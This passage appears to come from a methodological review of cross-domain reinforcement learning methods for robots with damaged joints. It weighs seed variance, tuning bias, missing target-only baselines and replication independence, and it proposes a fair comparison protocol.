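*MOBODY* reports that IQL led DARA by 16 points on the cheetah at five times normal gravity. With three seeds and standard deviations of 23 and 17, the standard error of that difference is about 17 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Leads across many tasks are more convincing, unless one or two tasks account for most of the average.

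Tuning can also create an apparent lead. In the sensitivity tests for DROCO, Qiao and colleagues tried four values for each of two settings, which allows 16 combinations. The best values varied by task. Suppose all 16 combinations were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 5 over five seeds, which is typical of DROCO's results. The highest-scoring combination would, on average, score about 4 points above its true performance. This is much less than DROCO's lead over mixing, but more than the gain from either earlier filter.

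Qiao and colleagues tuned DVDF, the filter that also accounts for how good an action is, less freely. They tried alternatives for its two main settings on four tasks, then fixed those settings for all tasks. On the 16 tasks that DVDF shares with DROCO, it averaged 71 with either of its two underlying filters, slightly above DROCO's 69. A method with fixed settings can therefore beat mixing by a wide margin.

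A single setting can also greatly change a baseline's results. When Lyu and colleagues adapted H2O to recorded source data, they raised the strength of its penalty on uncertain values from the recommended 0.01 to 10 because the method then performed better. With the original value, H2O would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to how it handles the dynamics. They also used essentially the same settings for each method across tasks, which they say may partly explain why some methods did poorly.

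### Mixing can be too easy to beat

When source data do harm, a method that removes only some of it will still beat mixing, so training on the target data alone is the harder test. On eight gravity and friction tasks, the methods had these average scores:

| Robot | Mixed IQL, in *MOBODY* | *MOBODY* | Target data only, from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 39.5 | 52.8 | 40.5 |
| Walker | 29.0 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

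On the walker, MOBODY scores 22 points higher than mixing but has no lead over a policy trained without the source data. On the cheetah, its lead over such a policy is almost as large as its lead over mixing, so source data clearly can help.

The main restricted-joint tables in *MOBODY* and in the DROCO and DVDF papers do not include a baseline trained on the target alone. They show that the new methods use mixed data better than IQL does, but not whether a robot with a damaged joint needed the source data at all. ODRL's comparison of six online methods also omits this baseline. The 2020 DARC experiments included it, and it needed far more target data than DARC on most tasks.

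### Who repeated the tests

ODRL tests DARC, DARA, H2O and BOSA independently, because none of its researchers developed those methods. DARC worked well on the hand, but mixing the data was often competitive elsewhere. The benchmark is less independent for PAR and VGDF, which some of its researchers helped develop. Hemo and colleagues tested these two methods more independently and found that neither had much advantage over mixing unless the change in physics was large. Even then, PAR deteriorated along with mixing on the walker.

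Guo, Wang and colleagues tested DARC with a broken target, the direction of transfer that suits it best, and their findings also support the 2020 result.

The DROCO and DVDF papers report identical scores for the older baselines IQL, DARA, BOSA, IGDF and OTDF on the 16 tasks they share, and both have the same first author. The second set of scores therefore adds no evidence that another team would obtain the same results.

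### What physical robots add

ODRL mainly tests transfer from one simulator to another. Two reward-correction methods, DARA and DARS, have also run on real four-legged robots. DARA's correction helped a robot travel farther over stairs, and DARS learned skills on a robot with a broken leg faster than fine-tuning did.

These tests show that classifiers can learn something useful from real recordings, but not that reward correction beats simple mixing. DARA's real recordings contained no rewards, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm could not have trained on them. DARA's ability to use such data is a practical advantage, but ODRL does not measure it because every target transition there includes its reward.

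Simulated tests also usually leave out the trials needed to choose a method's settings. Trying 16 combinations on the cheetah, with five seeds and ten episodes per seed, takes 800,000 steps. That is eight times ODRL's online target budget and about 11 hours of running. Researchers can freely run these trials in a simulated target, but on a damaged robot they would cause further wear. Returns in the source are too unreliable to replace them.

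A ranking from simulation is therefore most relevant to a real robot when the robot's fault is similar to the simulated ones, the robot can measure its state and reward, and the method works with fixed settings. It is much less relevant to a robot that has several faults at once or sensors that miss part of what is happening. A large gain across many simulated faults is a good reason to try a method on hardware, but a lead of two or three points is too small to justify a trial.

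### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would break the same joint once in the target and once in the source, with the same amount and quality of target data each time. It would include both a dead motor and a restricted range of motion, since the two faults affect different steps.

Every method would get the same number of target steps, including those used to choose settings. Researchers would tune on one group of faults and report results on another. They would build each specialised method on the same ordinary algorithm and compare it with fine-tuning and with training on source data alone, target data alone and a mixture of the two. RLPD would be a sensible choice for the online target tests.

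The number of seeds needed would depend on how much scores vary on the task. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 5, two seeds per method are enough to make a 10-point difference twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 20, as on the cheetah at five times normal gravity, it takes 32 seeds per method.

The last step would be to repeat the test on a physical robot with a motor that researchers can disable and restore, recording falls and hours of operation along with the return. If a specialised method beat mixing but not training on the target data alone, the source data would not have helped. If it beat both with the same amount of target data, and in both directions between the working and disabled motor, its added complexity would be justified.
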